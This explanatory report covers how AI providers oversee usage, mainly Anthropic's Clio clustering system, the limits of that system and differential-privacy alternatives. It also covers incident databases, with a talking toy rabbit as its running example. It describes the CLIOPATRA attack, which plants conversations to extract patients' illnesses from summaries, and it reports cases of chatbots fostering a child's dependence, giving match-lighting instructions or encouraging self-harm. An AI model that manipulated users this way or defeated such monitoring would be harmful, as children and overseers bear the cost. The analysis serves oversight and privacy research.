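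Some harms don't show up in any single answer. Akpinar and colleagues argue that one affectionate remark from a chatbot may be harmless, but repeated or escalating remarks may harm some people. They therefore count risky behaviours over time without labelling any one answer as harmful. In a set of longer conversations, these behaviours continued from one answer to the next far more often than expected by chance.

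Counting repeated messages would help detect a toy rabbit that tells a child every day how lonely it gets without her, but it wouldn't show that she is five. The provider would need that information from the toymaker, perhaps through a sign-up question like Anthropic's, and could then set stricter thresholds for the toymaker's account.

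## Grouping conversations to find patterns of use

A classifier can find only the harms that somebody has already described. To learn about unexpected uses, a provider can group similar conversations into clusters and have staff read a short description of each cluster. This method costs little and is fairly accurate for common uses. It is much worse at showing what a single product does or finding a rare misuse, and the version that Anthropic uses for published research deliberately hides small clusters.

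Anthropic has published a detailed account of its system, which it launched as Clio in December 2024 and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

### From four conversations to a map of topics

Suppose Claude handles these four conversations on the same day:

- A five-year-old asks a talking plush rabbit where the moon goes in the morning.
- A teacher asks Anthropic's chat app how to explain the phases of the moon to a class of six-year-olds.
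- A baker gives his name and town and asks how to close his shop, which owes $80,000.
- A program logged in as an ordinary user asks for 40 search keywords about mattresses.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out the steps that follow.

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants overall. The answer can be at most two sentences long and must leave out names, places and other identifying details.
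2. A smaller model turns each answer into a vector, in this case a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share few words.
3. A method called k-means sorts the vectors into *k* groups. It starts with *k* points, assigns each vector to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
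5. Claude writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining cluster. It works from 50 answers inside the cluster and the 50 closest answers outside it, so that the title can state what sets the cluster apart.
6. Claude checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary contains private information.
7. Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

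The four conversations might end up like this:

| Conversation | Answer to the set question | Cluster | Broader heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child and rabbit | Wants to know where the moon goes in the morning | Explain astronomy to young children | Education |
| Teacher | Wants to explain the moon's phases to a class | Explain astronomy to young children | Education |
| Baker | Wants to close a small business that has debts | Advise on closing a business | Business and law |
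| Program | Wants search keywords about mattresses | Generate search keywords | Marketing |

The first step removes the baker's name and town, as Anthropic intended, but unfortunately it also removes any mention of the rabbit. Because the set question was about the request, the child's conversation is grouped with the teacher's, and nothing in the cluster's title indicates that a toy was involved.

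An analyst could ask a different question, such as what kind of product the developer's instructions describe, and cluster the answers. But Anthropic grouped requests by task in its published results for API traffic.

Using many clusters keeps unusual conversations from getting lost among ordinary ones, but it also means somebody has to read thousands of titles. Anthropic adjusts the number of clusters, *k*, to the size of the sample and keeps the exact values secret, because an attacker could use them to estimate how much coordinated misuse would go unnoticed.

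### What a run costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Reading the conversations made up $45.00 of this, writing the titles and summaries $3.75, and building the hierarchy six cents. A person who spent one minute on each conversation would need about 1,670 hours.

The estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. API requests can be much longer, but even at 10,000 tokens each, the same run would cost about $274, a negligible amount for a model provider. The estimate leaves out the salaries of the people who read the clusters and investigate the suspicious ones.

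### How accurate the clusters are

Anthropic tested Clio on conversations whose topics it already knew. The team chose 20 broad subjects, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within them and write 19,476 conversations on those topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations without knowing the subjects, then assigned each cluster to whichever of the 20 subjects fitted best. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did about equally well in every language.

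A second test used 19,488 conversations on 18 worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, and accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping subjects and partly to Claude's reluctance to engage with such material. That reluctance probably also made the test conversations less realistic.

Both tests measure whether the system puts a conversation under the correct heading, but the headings are very broad, so a system could score 94% and still fail to distinguish a talking toy from an app that writes bedtime stories. Claude both wrote and summarised the test conversations, so they may have been easier for it to summarise than real ones.

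The team therefore checked some real conversations by hand. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. Summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests, usually the less harmful ones. Favouring the more harmful requests is sensible for safety work, but it relies on Claude recognising them. If a child chats with a rabbit about the moon, then dinosaurs, then matches, the summary may leave out the matches.

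Anthropic gave its research partners further warnings in 2026. About 10% of conversations in its chat app cover more than one topic, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Cluster titles tend to make conversations sound worse than they are, because Claude is instructed to name harmful behaviour plainly. Legal guidance, for example, might be titled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a behaviour is, and recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

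Large changes are probably still meaningful. In its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic reported that tax-related clusters were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Growth in a cluster from 1.9% to 2.3% of traffic between two runs would be much weaker evidence of a real change.

### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic uses the system in two different ways, and the choice largely determines what it can learn about other companies' products.

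| | Research runs | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small clusters | Dropped or merged | Kept |
| Check of summaries for private details | Yes | No |
| Link to individual accounts | No | Yes, for a few authorised staff |
| Traffic from other companies' products | None in 2024, some direct API traffic since 2025 | Some direct API traffic |

The research runs in the 2024 paper left out all business customers, including everyone who used the API. Anthropic has since relaxed this exclusion. For the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, it clustered a million API records from the previous month, each containing one request and its answer. The records came from customers who accounted for about half of Anthropic's direct API traffic.

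The 15 largest clusters covered about half of the traffic in the sample. Most were about software, and the two largest, on solving technical problems and building web pages, each had about 6% of the traffic. None of the 15 cluster titles named a product. One title, "Develop and manage professional business software and service systems", could describe thousands of products.

Even a very popular product might not get a cluster of its own in a research run, because each cluster needs a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations. On the API, an account usually belongs to a developer. If 100,000 children talked to the same brand of rabbit, all their conversations could come from one account, and a cluster of only those conversations would probably have too few accounts. Anthropic hasn't explained exactly how it counts accounts on the API, but this outcome would fit its privacy rules,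 which treat anything that could identify a small business as private. Anthropic also promises, in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, that research runs never analyse a specific customer's behaviour.

Safety runs don't have these restrictions. Anthropic's staff can see small clusters and trace a suspicious one to the accounts behind it, so they could in principle find the rabbit and its maker. Anthropic hasn't said how much API traffic the safety runs include, so it is unclear how often staff could do this. Tamkin and colleagues mention only a "subset" of direct traffic, with some accounts excluded, such as trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Direct traffic also excludes products that reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex.

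### What the safety runs found

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which safety runs led Anthropic to remove accounts.

In one case, a large cluster consisted of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many different accounts. Any single request would have looked like ordinary marketing, as with the mattress keywords above. When staff examined the accounts, they found that somebody was coordinating them to produce spam. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a blog post about the system, dates the discovery to late September 2024.

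Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt. Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for a single explicit conversation, but it acted here because the accounts were coordinated. In the third case, the owners of several accounts with unusually heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude without permission.

Searching for identical text would have missed several of these attempts, because the wording or format varied. Clustering by meaning put them together anyway.

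Safety runs also helped Anthropic look for problems it hadn't predicted. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it clustered a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Before that year's US elections, it clustered conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning that its policy prohibits, such as writing campaign material.

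All these published results come from use of Anthropic's own chat app. The company says it also does safety runs on API traffic, but it released no results from them in the paper, so outsiders can't tell how well they work on other companies' products.

Grouping conversations may work less well on the API. Hundreds of chat accounts that send nearly identical prompts are suspicious, but a toymaker's server sends the same instructions with every child's question. Staff would have to look for something else, such as supposedly unrelated developers whose products send the same unusual requests.

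At least in 2024, Anthropic didn't act automatically against accounts because of the cluster they were in. That seems wise, since about 3% of conversations were in the wrong cluster. In a spam cluster of 1,000 conversations, about 30 might have nothing to do with spam.

### Where clusters and classifiers disagree

Clusters can also show where a provider's classifiers go wrong. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was in a sample of 500,000 chats, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

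The disagreements included both false positives and false negatives. The classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with CVs, perhaps because a CV is full of personal details and Anthropic bans tracking people. They also flagged harmless questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, and only 31% in one about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

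These clusters don't give exact error rates. Some conversations in the role-play cluster may have been harmless, and Claude may have refused some of the harmful requests that the classifiers missed. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct because they had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of 200 conversations. The classifiers had flagged half of those 200, which probably made them easier to rank than everyday conversations.

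The comparison is still an easy way to find where a classifier needs work, since a reviewer can start with the clusters where the two measures differ most. It can't reveal mistakes that both measures share. The rating question didn't mention the user's age, for example, so Claude could miss the same faults in toys that the classifiers miss.

### Three outside teams try the system

The three outside groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot designed their own research runs. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outsiders carried out public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

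- A Stanford University laboratory studied how people work with AI, including how much control they keep and where things go wrong.
- A University of Oxford laboratory studied how people feel while using Claude and how this relates to Claude's behaviour.
- METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding agents save.

Stanford and Oxford used conversations from the chat app, and METR used ones from Claude Code. The pilot included no API data, so researchers couldn't have used it to answer questions about talking toys or any other product built by another company.

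The teams could ask almost anything that Claude could answer by reading a conversation. They received only cluster descriptions and counts, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy and for material that might compromise users' privacy, reveal its own confidential information, or help people break its rules. Otherwise, the teams could publish their findings, even if these embarrassed the company.

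For the Stanford study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 17 questions and got back 891 clusters based on 249,834 conversations. Of the conversations they could assess, 56% involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people, is hard to undo or has a large impact. Because 34% of the conversations contained no task to assess, the share of all conversations was apparently about 37%, although Anthropic's announcement described it as over half of Claude conversations.

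Shao and colleagues tested each question by comparing Claude's answers with their own on ten conversations from WildChat. At first the answers matched only 56% of the time, so the team kept rewriting the questions until all the answers matched. That isn't strong evidence of accuracy, because the team tested the final wording on the same conversations it had used to improve it. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

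WildChat conversations are also more casual and creative than Claude's usual traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on the real data. The outside teams couldn't check the results by reading the real conversations. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it suspected that poor wording had distorted the answers.

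Anthropic also decided which results the teams received. It says it shared most clusters that described misuse and withheld those that explained how people had got round its safeguards. Among the open-ended clusters it reviewed, those it withheld or edited accounted for 3% to 4.3% of conversations in each study. Shao and colleagues describe the removed conversations more broadly, as ones that broke Anthropic's usage policies. Anyone using the public data to study misuse would need to know which description is right.

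When a research run reveals misuse, Anthropic passes the grouped results to its Safeguards team, so these runs can help with enforcement without identifying anyone.

The pilot was slow. The partnerships began in February 2026, the conversations date from April and May, and Stanford's paper appeared in November. Anthropic staff reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. They may be able to speed this up, but at the pilot's pace, a toy that went on sale in April could be in many homes before a paper about its use appeared in November.

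### Similar systems elsewhere

Other companies have sorted conversations by purpose. Tamkin and colleagues mention a Microsoft analysis that found 25 categories of use in 80,000 Bing Copilot conversations and an OpenAI analysis that found 66 common uses in 10,000 ChatGPT conversations. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared Anthropic's figures with a larger ChatGPT analysis from 2025 and found important similarities. The Microsoft and OpenAI studies covered the companies' own assistants, so they have the same gap as Anthropic's pilot.

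Urania, a research system outlined in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), groups conversations in much the same way but adds random noise to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

An application developer could use the method too. A toymaker, for example, has its toy's conversations and knows they come from a toy, so it could ask much better questions about them than Anthropic can. The method costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so the price shouldn't stop it. A regulator could ask the toymaker for the resulting clusters, which would expose far less about the children than the transcripts would, but it would have to trust the toymaker to choose its questions honestly.

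### Why rare misuse disappears

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular misuse, such as a toy helping an adult stalker find out where a child lives. A sample of 250,000 conversations, like those in the pilot, would contain about 25 cases.

Anthropic doesn't publish its minimum cluster size. If it is 50, as in the similar research system described in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), a research run would drop even a perfect cluster of all 25 cases or merge it with another. The sample would have to be twice as large to contain 50 cases on average, and would need about 620,000 conversations for a 95% chance of at least 50.

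A safety run has no minimum, but the cases of misuse could still go unnoticed. Stanford's sample had 185 clusters of user requests, averaging about 1,350 conversations each. If all 25 cases fell into one average-sized cluster, they would make up less than 2% of it. Claude bases the cluster's title partly on 50 randomly chosen answers, and there is about a 39% chance that none of them would be a case of misuse. If one or two were, the title would probably still describe the rest.

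Smaller clusters help. With 100 conversations per cluster, the 25 cases would make up a quarter of their cluster, and about 12 of the 50 answers would describe the misuse. But the sample would have 2,500 clusters, which would take about 42 hours to read at a minute each. The cases might also be spread over several clusters.

Another solution is to filter the conversations first. Clio can have Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation and then cluster only those where the answer is yes, as Anthropic did before the elections. A provider could ask whether the user seems to be talking to a toy. Suppose it screened 10 million conversations, and the 1% that passed included all the misuse. Those 100,000 conversations would contain 1,000 cases of misuse, or one in 100, which is plenty to form a cluster. At 2024 prices and 1,000 tokens per conversation, screening and clustering would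 cost about $2,800.

Filtering loses some of grouping's advantage over a classifier, since somebody has to know roughly where to look. It can still reveal unexpected problems, because a provider that decides to look at toys doesn't have to guess what might be wrong with them. Clio also accepts simple text filters, so staff could search developers' instructions for words like "plush" and "toy" at almost no cost. That search would miss any toymaker whose instructions ask only for short, cheerful answers.

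## What grouped summaries can leak, and what stronger privacy costs

A provider protects most people by publishing descriptions of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves, but a description can still repeat what one conversation contained. Clio's filters reduce this risk but, unlike a method called differential privacy, set no limit on it. However, differential privacy makes the results less precise and hides a lone abuser as thoroughly as anyone else.

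### How a group description can expose one person

Suppose a provider publishes a cluster titled "Advise parents of children with diabetes", with 50 conversations from 50 accounts. Normally a reader learns nothing about any one family. But if one person used 49 of those accounts, anything in the description that this person didn't write must have come from the one other person in the group. Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster doesn't ensure that the accounts belong to different people.

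Subtraction can also reveal a hidden group. In an example from Anthropic, the summary of a cluster of 100 conversations lists 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, so the one conversation left out must be "high". Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a fact about an identifiable person or small group.

The most obvious danger is that a summary copies private details from the conversations. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics, each with a 60% chance of containing planted strings such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers. A program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 (96%) had at least one in their description. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) leaked, because each description quoted very little.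 A provider shouldn't publish such descriptions when so many of them leak something, although the risk for one user is closer to the 2.8%.

Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything shaped like an email address, a phone number, a US postcode or a planted string. Nothing leaked, but only 32 clusters remained. The deletion probably prevented most of the leaks. All 32 clusters contained planted strings, and only two of the original 52 had not leaked, so at least 30 of the 32 would presumably have leaked without it. The test also favored the deletion program, which was built to recognize the planted strings. It would miss a person described by their job, their town and the date of something they posted.

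Clio's summaries don't quote conversations, so these figures don't apply to it directly.

### Why several filters give no guarantee

Tamkin and colleagues concede that none of Clio's protections is perfect, but report that together they reduced private information to undetectable levels in a test on 5,000 conversations. How far to trust such results depends on whether the protections fail independently. If each of four protections misses 10% of private details, one detail in 10,000 gets past all four when their failures are unrelated (0.1⁴), but one in ten does when they all miss the same details. Three of Clio's four protections rely on language models following instructions, so their failures could easily be related. A test on ordinary conversations also reveals little about how well the protections work on conversations written to get past them.

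For *CLIOPATRA*, researchers from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google attacked a local copy of Clio. They added an artificial medical chat about one patient to 1,000 chats from WildChat, then repeated this for 100 patients. The attacker was an outsider who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the patient's illness by adding conversations to the pool and reading the finished summaries.

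The attack worked best on a copy that used Alibaba's Qwen models, where the attacker named an illness for 65 of the 100 patients and was almost always right. On a copy that used Claude models, as Anthropic's system does, the attacker named an illness for only 17 patients but was right every time. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone gave the right answer for 22% of patients, but the attacker could not tell which guesses were right.

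Larger pools were safer. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the Claude copy revealed the illness of 26% of patients in a pool of 1,000 chats, 8% in a pool of 10,000 and 2% in a pool of 100,000. The last figure is a rough estimate because it represents two patients, but exposing two medical records would still be a serious breach.

Clio's final check uses a model to review each summary for private details. The team had left this check out of the attack and tested it separately on 163 summaries that had revealed an illness. It flagged none of them and gave the top privacy rating to more than half, partly because it treated age and gender as common information.

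### Anthropic's answer

When the team reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and described measures it was exploring, including better filtering and tighter access.

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of an outside audit of the clusters from its pilot with three research groups. A privacy team at Imperial College London had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and access to all the clusters being released, and it couldn't re-identify anyone.

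Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical because the attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or questions in advance, and the planted text would have to survive random sampling, automated checks and staff review. For example, if Anthropic sampled 250,000 conversations from 100 million (an invented total), each would have a 0.25% chance of selection. An attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have a 99.75% chance of being left out.

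The *CLIOPATRA* team replied that the audit had assumed too weak an attacker. Outside researchers, or people they know, may learn about a study's design early. METR's study, for example, compared usage before and after a model release, so anyone who knew the plan could have guessed roughly when to plant conversations. The team also cited an Anthropic report for the claim that malicious actors routinely send Claude huge numbers of conversations.

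The Imperial team couldn't have tested this attack, because it received clusters that Anthropic had already produced. Its audit is good evidence that this release exposed nobody to an ordinary snooper, but it provides almost no evidence about planted conversations.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect what gets published, usually by adding random noise. Let *M* be the program that produces the results, *D* a set of conversations, and *D′* the same set with one conversation added or removed. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

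Pr(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

Adding or removing one conversation can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ (delta). A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. Delta is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails, and is often around one in a million.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. The table ignores δ and shows how sure the published results could make that reader.

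| ε | Largest change in likelihood (e^ε) | Reader's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

These limits hold even if the reader knows, or wrote, every other conversation in the data, so the method protects against planted conversations. They also hold whatever anyone later does with the published results. But each new release from the same data weakens the limits, because the epsilons add up.

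The definition above protects one conversation. A child who talks to a toy rabbit every day for three months may have 90 conversations, and the epsilons for those conversations also add up. An ε of 0.04 per conversation could become 3.6 for the child.

### Urania, step by step

Tamkin and colleagues didn't use differential privacy for Clio because it is difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. In *URANIA*, a Google project, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by writing the descriptions from keywords.

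1. A language model summarises each conversation, and another model turns the summary into a vector, as in Clio.
2. A noisy version of k-means finds the cluster centres, so that no single conversation can move a centre very much. Each conversation joins the nearest centre, but Urania never publishes which conversations went where.
3. Urania adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that fall below a minimum.
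4. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
5. A language model writes the title and summary from those keywords alone. It never sees a user's words, so it can't repeat them.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They checked how many topics it preserved from a simplified version of Clio that has no formal privacy guarantee. Each total below is the sum of the epsilons for the separate steps, including the step that builds the keyword list.

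| Total ε | Topics preserved | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 91% | not given |
| 17 | 72% | about 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | about 3,300 |
| 8 | 27% | not given |
| 5 | 8% | about 300 |

The strictest setting lost 92% of the topics, and its privacy guarantee is still fairly weak judged against the previous table. Liu and colleagues attribute the lost topics mainly to the noisy clustering, which finds fewer useful centres as privacy tightens.

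The keyword list also limits what a summary can describe. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the ordinary system put the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". If the list lacked the word "toy", conversations with a talking toy rabbit could end up under a similarly broad label. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time, but when it scored the two systems' summaries separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

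The team also tested whether a simple detector could tell from the summaries if one sensitive conversation was among 100. The detector scored 0.58 on the ordinary system and 0.53 on Urania, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only 200 runs, that gap could easily be due to chance. The mathematical proof is much better evidence for Urania than this test.

The *CLIOPATRA* attack is a harder test. At an ε of 25, the attacker got between 15% and 51% of answers right, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. At an ε of 50, the attacker got between 58% and 100% right. Both ε values are far too high for a meaningful guarantee, as the team acknowledges, so the improvement at 25 is encouraging. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both papers, so the attack on Clio and the proposed remedy are not independent.

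### Newer private methods

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) drops the clustering. A language model picks keywords for each conversation, a noisy threshold removes the rare ones, and a model turns the rest into topics. With stronger privacy, the topics become broader rather than random. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from general knowledge, which might look convincing but would not describe the data. On a collection of more than a million short requests, a run cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

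*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to answer. A model works out which facts those questions require, such as the topic and the kind of help requested, and sorts each conversation into categories. SHIP drops rare categories that fall below a noisy threshold, and a model suggests others to fill the gaps. SHIP then publishes a table of artificial records whose totals and combinations of categories roughly match those of the real conversations.

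At an ε of 1, an AI agent using only SHIP's table correctly answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat. It answered 45% correctly with the best of the other private methods and 6% with Urania. Urania wasn't designed for such questions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SHIP and the answer key both arrange categories in three levels, which may have favoured SHIP. SHIP's accuracy was lower at an ε of 10 (59%) than at 1, so some of these differences are probably noise.

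A provider could include the type of product and the user's apparent age among SHIP's facts. Anyone with the table could then estimate how often toys talk to young children. But somebody has to think of the question first, and much of the reason for clustering is to find patterns nobody thought to ask about.

Google has used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Google's Gemini assistant to make or edit images. It reports statistics on about 830 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, far stricter than anything in the original Urania tests. Random sampling probably made this easier, since most conversations never entered the analysis.

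The researchers couldn't check the labels against the conversations, so they treat the results as a guide to direction and rank. They also couldn't tell whether two conversations came from the same person. Even without these limits, the study would have been poor at finding misuse, because the researchers dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations and any conversation that fitted none of their five categories. Those categories were all ordinary uses, such as marketing and education.

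### What a release threshold hides

A formula from Liu and colleagues shows what happens to small groups. Suppose a provider publishes a list of topics, and each conversation counts towards one topic. The provider adds noise to each count and publishes the topic only if the result is above a threshold τ:

τ = (1/ε) × ln[(e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1) × δ)], rounded up

With an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the threshold is 14. The noise is between −3 and +3 about 97% of the time.

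| Conversations on the topic | Chance that the topic appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 2.6 million |
| 5 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 14 | 27% |
| 20 | 99.8% |
| 5,000 | 100% |

Stronger privacy raises the threshold. With an ε of 0.1 it would be 109. If each conversation could count towards five topics instead of one, it would be 66 even with an ε of 1.

Suppose one man has 500 conversations in which he tries to find out where a child lives. A privacy guarantee that covers each conversation separately would let the topic appear in the summaries, but one that covers each person would count him only once, so the topic would almost certainly stay hidden. Better engineering couldn't remove this flaw, because the formula protects the man and the child in exactly the same way.

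Collecting more data helps only when many people are involved, because a lone abuser counts as one person toward the threshold however large the sample is. A thousand cases from 1,000 people easily pass the threshold, provided that the system gives them their own topic.

A small product can disappear in the same way, and so can a big one on the API, where all of a product's users may count as one account, as they may under Clio's minimum group size. If all of a toy rabbit's young users counted as one account, its topic would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

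Less formal protections also remove useful detail. The Imperial auditors linked one of Anthropic's clusters to a popular open-source project because the description contained phrases distinctive of that project. Anthropic didn't consider this a privacy violation, but it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially and remove such phrasing. Those changes would take out clues that could help someone find out which products run on Claude.

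### Public statistics and investigations

Differential privacy suits public statistics because readers mostly want to know about common uses, which remain visible after noise is added, and because a provider can't take back a published table if somebody later invents a better attack. For the most sensitive subjects, a small ε is worth the lost detail.

Staff conducting an investigation need to see small groups, exact text and the accounts responsible, so Clio has separate safety runs. In those runs, privacy depends on how few people can see the results and how well the provider supervises them. The safety runs still look for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

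A provider can do both with the same conversations, since differential privacy restricts only what the provider publishes. Differential privacy doesn't protect the stored conversations from a thief or a curious employee.

A regulator with questions about one toy could use a private count if the count protected each child instead of each developer's account. Suppose 300 of the rabbit's 100,000 users had received instructions for lighting a match. With an ε of 1, the toymaker could report a noisy count that fell between 297 and 303 about 97% of the time. The regulator would learn that the rabbit was dangerous but almost nothing about any particular child. The toymaker would have to be able to tell its users apart and be willing to report the count.

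## Incident databases and reporting duties

Incident databases start from harm that someone experienced or witnessed, whereas classifiers and clustering start from conversations. The main databases are free for anyone to search, and they cover products whose conversations no model provider receives. But they rely mostly on press reports, may not identify the model behind a product, and can't show on their own whether products are getting safer. The new laws requiring companies to report incidents apply mainly to the makers of the largest models, so they cover few of the companies that build products on those models.

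### How an event becomes an entry

Suppose a five-year-old burns her hand after a talking plush rabbit explains how to light a match. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that such an event must pass before it appears in a public database:

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. They connect it with the toy instead of, say, an older brother.
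3. A record survives, such as the toy's transcript.
4. Somebody with the record tells a journalist, a court or a database.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

If each of the six filters let through half the cases that reached it, 1 in 64 would become an entry (0.5⁶). The real odds vary a lot. A shocking chatbot answer that spreads online in English has a good chance of being recorded, while harm that builds slowly for people in a country with little press coverage has almost none.

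The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs, relies on people to send in news articles, court filings and social media posts. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents systematically.

Editors then check each submission against the rules in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). They must look for a specific event and ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience. A near miss also counts if something outside the system prevented the harm. The rabbit's answer could therefore qualify if a parent took the matches away in time, but usually not if the rabbit's own filter blocked it.

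Each incident gets one numbered entry, and editors attach later articles and lawsuits about it. Editors also record the date, who was harmed, which system was involved, who developed it and who deployed it. For the rabbit, the model provider could appear as the developer and the toymaker as the deployer.

The database usually classes a bad answer that nobody acted on as an "issue" rather than an incident. Most faults that testers find in products they buy would therefore not count as incidents, including the GoLabs panda's instructions for lighting a match. Editors haven't always applied this distinction strictly. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and three of those entries described safety tests.

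### Three collections compared

The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, compiles the monitor using software instead of volunteers. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents (which have caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and events that are neither. A model then writes a summary and other details from three of the articles, and the software also checks for similar events already on the list.

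A third collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports under five schemes (MIT AI Risk Repository, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). It adds no events of its own, so finding the same trend in both collections is not independent confirmation.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | People submit sources and editors review them | Software collects news and language models sort it | Reports from the AI Incident Database |
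| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Actual harm, or a plausible risk of it | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | No separate collection of events |
| Later count | Entry numbers up to 1,618 by the end of July | About 17,000 incidents and hazards by mid-September | Depends on the AI Incident Database |

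The spring figures come from Mengesha and colleagues. The later ones come from Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and from the OECD's public list.

The OECD's larger total partly reflects duplicates. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become separate entries. A lawsuit six months after a death could therefore look like a second incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

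The databases also define incidents differently. The OECD's monitor has an entry for Bondu, the toy company whose administrators' panel exposed children's chats. The AI Incident Database's current rules would probably exclude this case because the fault was in the login system, not the AI, though a parent choosing a toy would still want to know about it.

Other collections use broader definitions still. AIAAIC, a manually curated collection, accepts "controversies" as well as incidents, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026).

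### Finding the model behind the product

One OECD entry concerns people who cheated in exams with smart glasses. Its machine-written explanation names two models, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a reader can tell which model providers might have records. Because it doesn't name the maker of the glasses, a provider that wanted to act would have to search its traffic for exam questions, which probably look much like ordinary homework.

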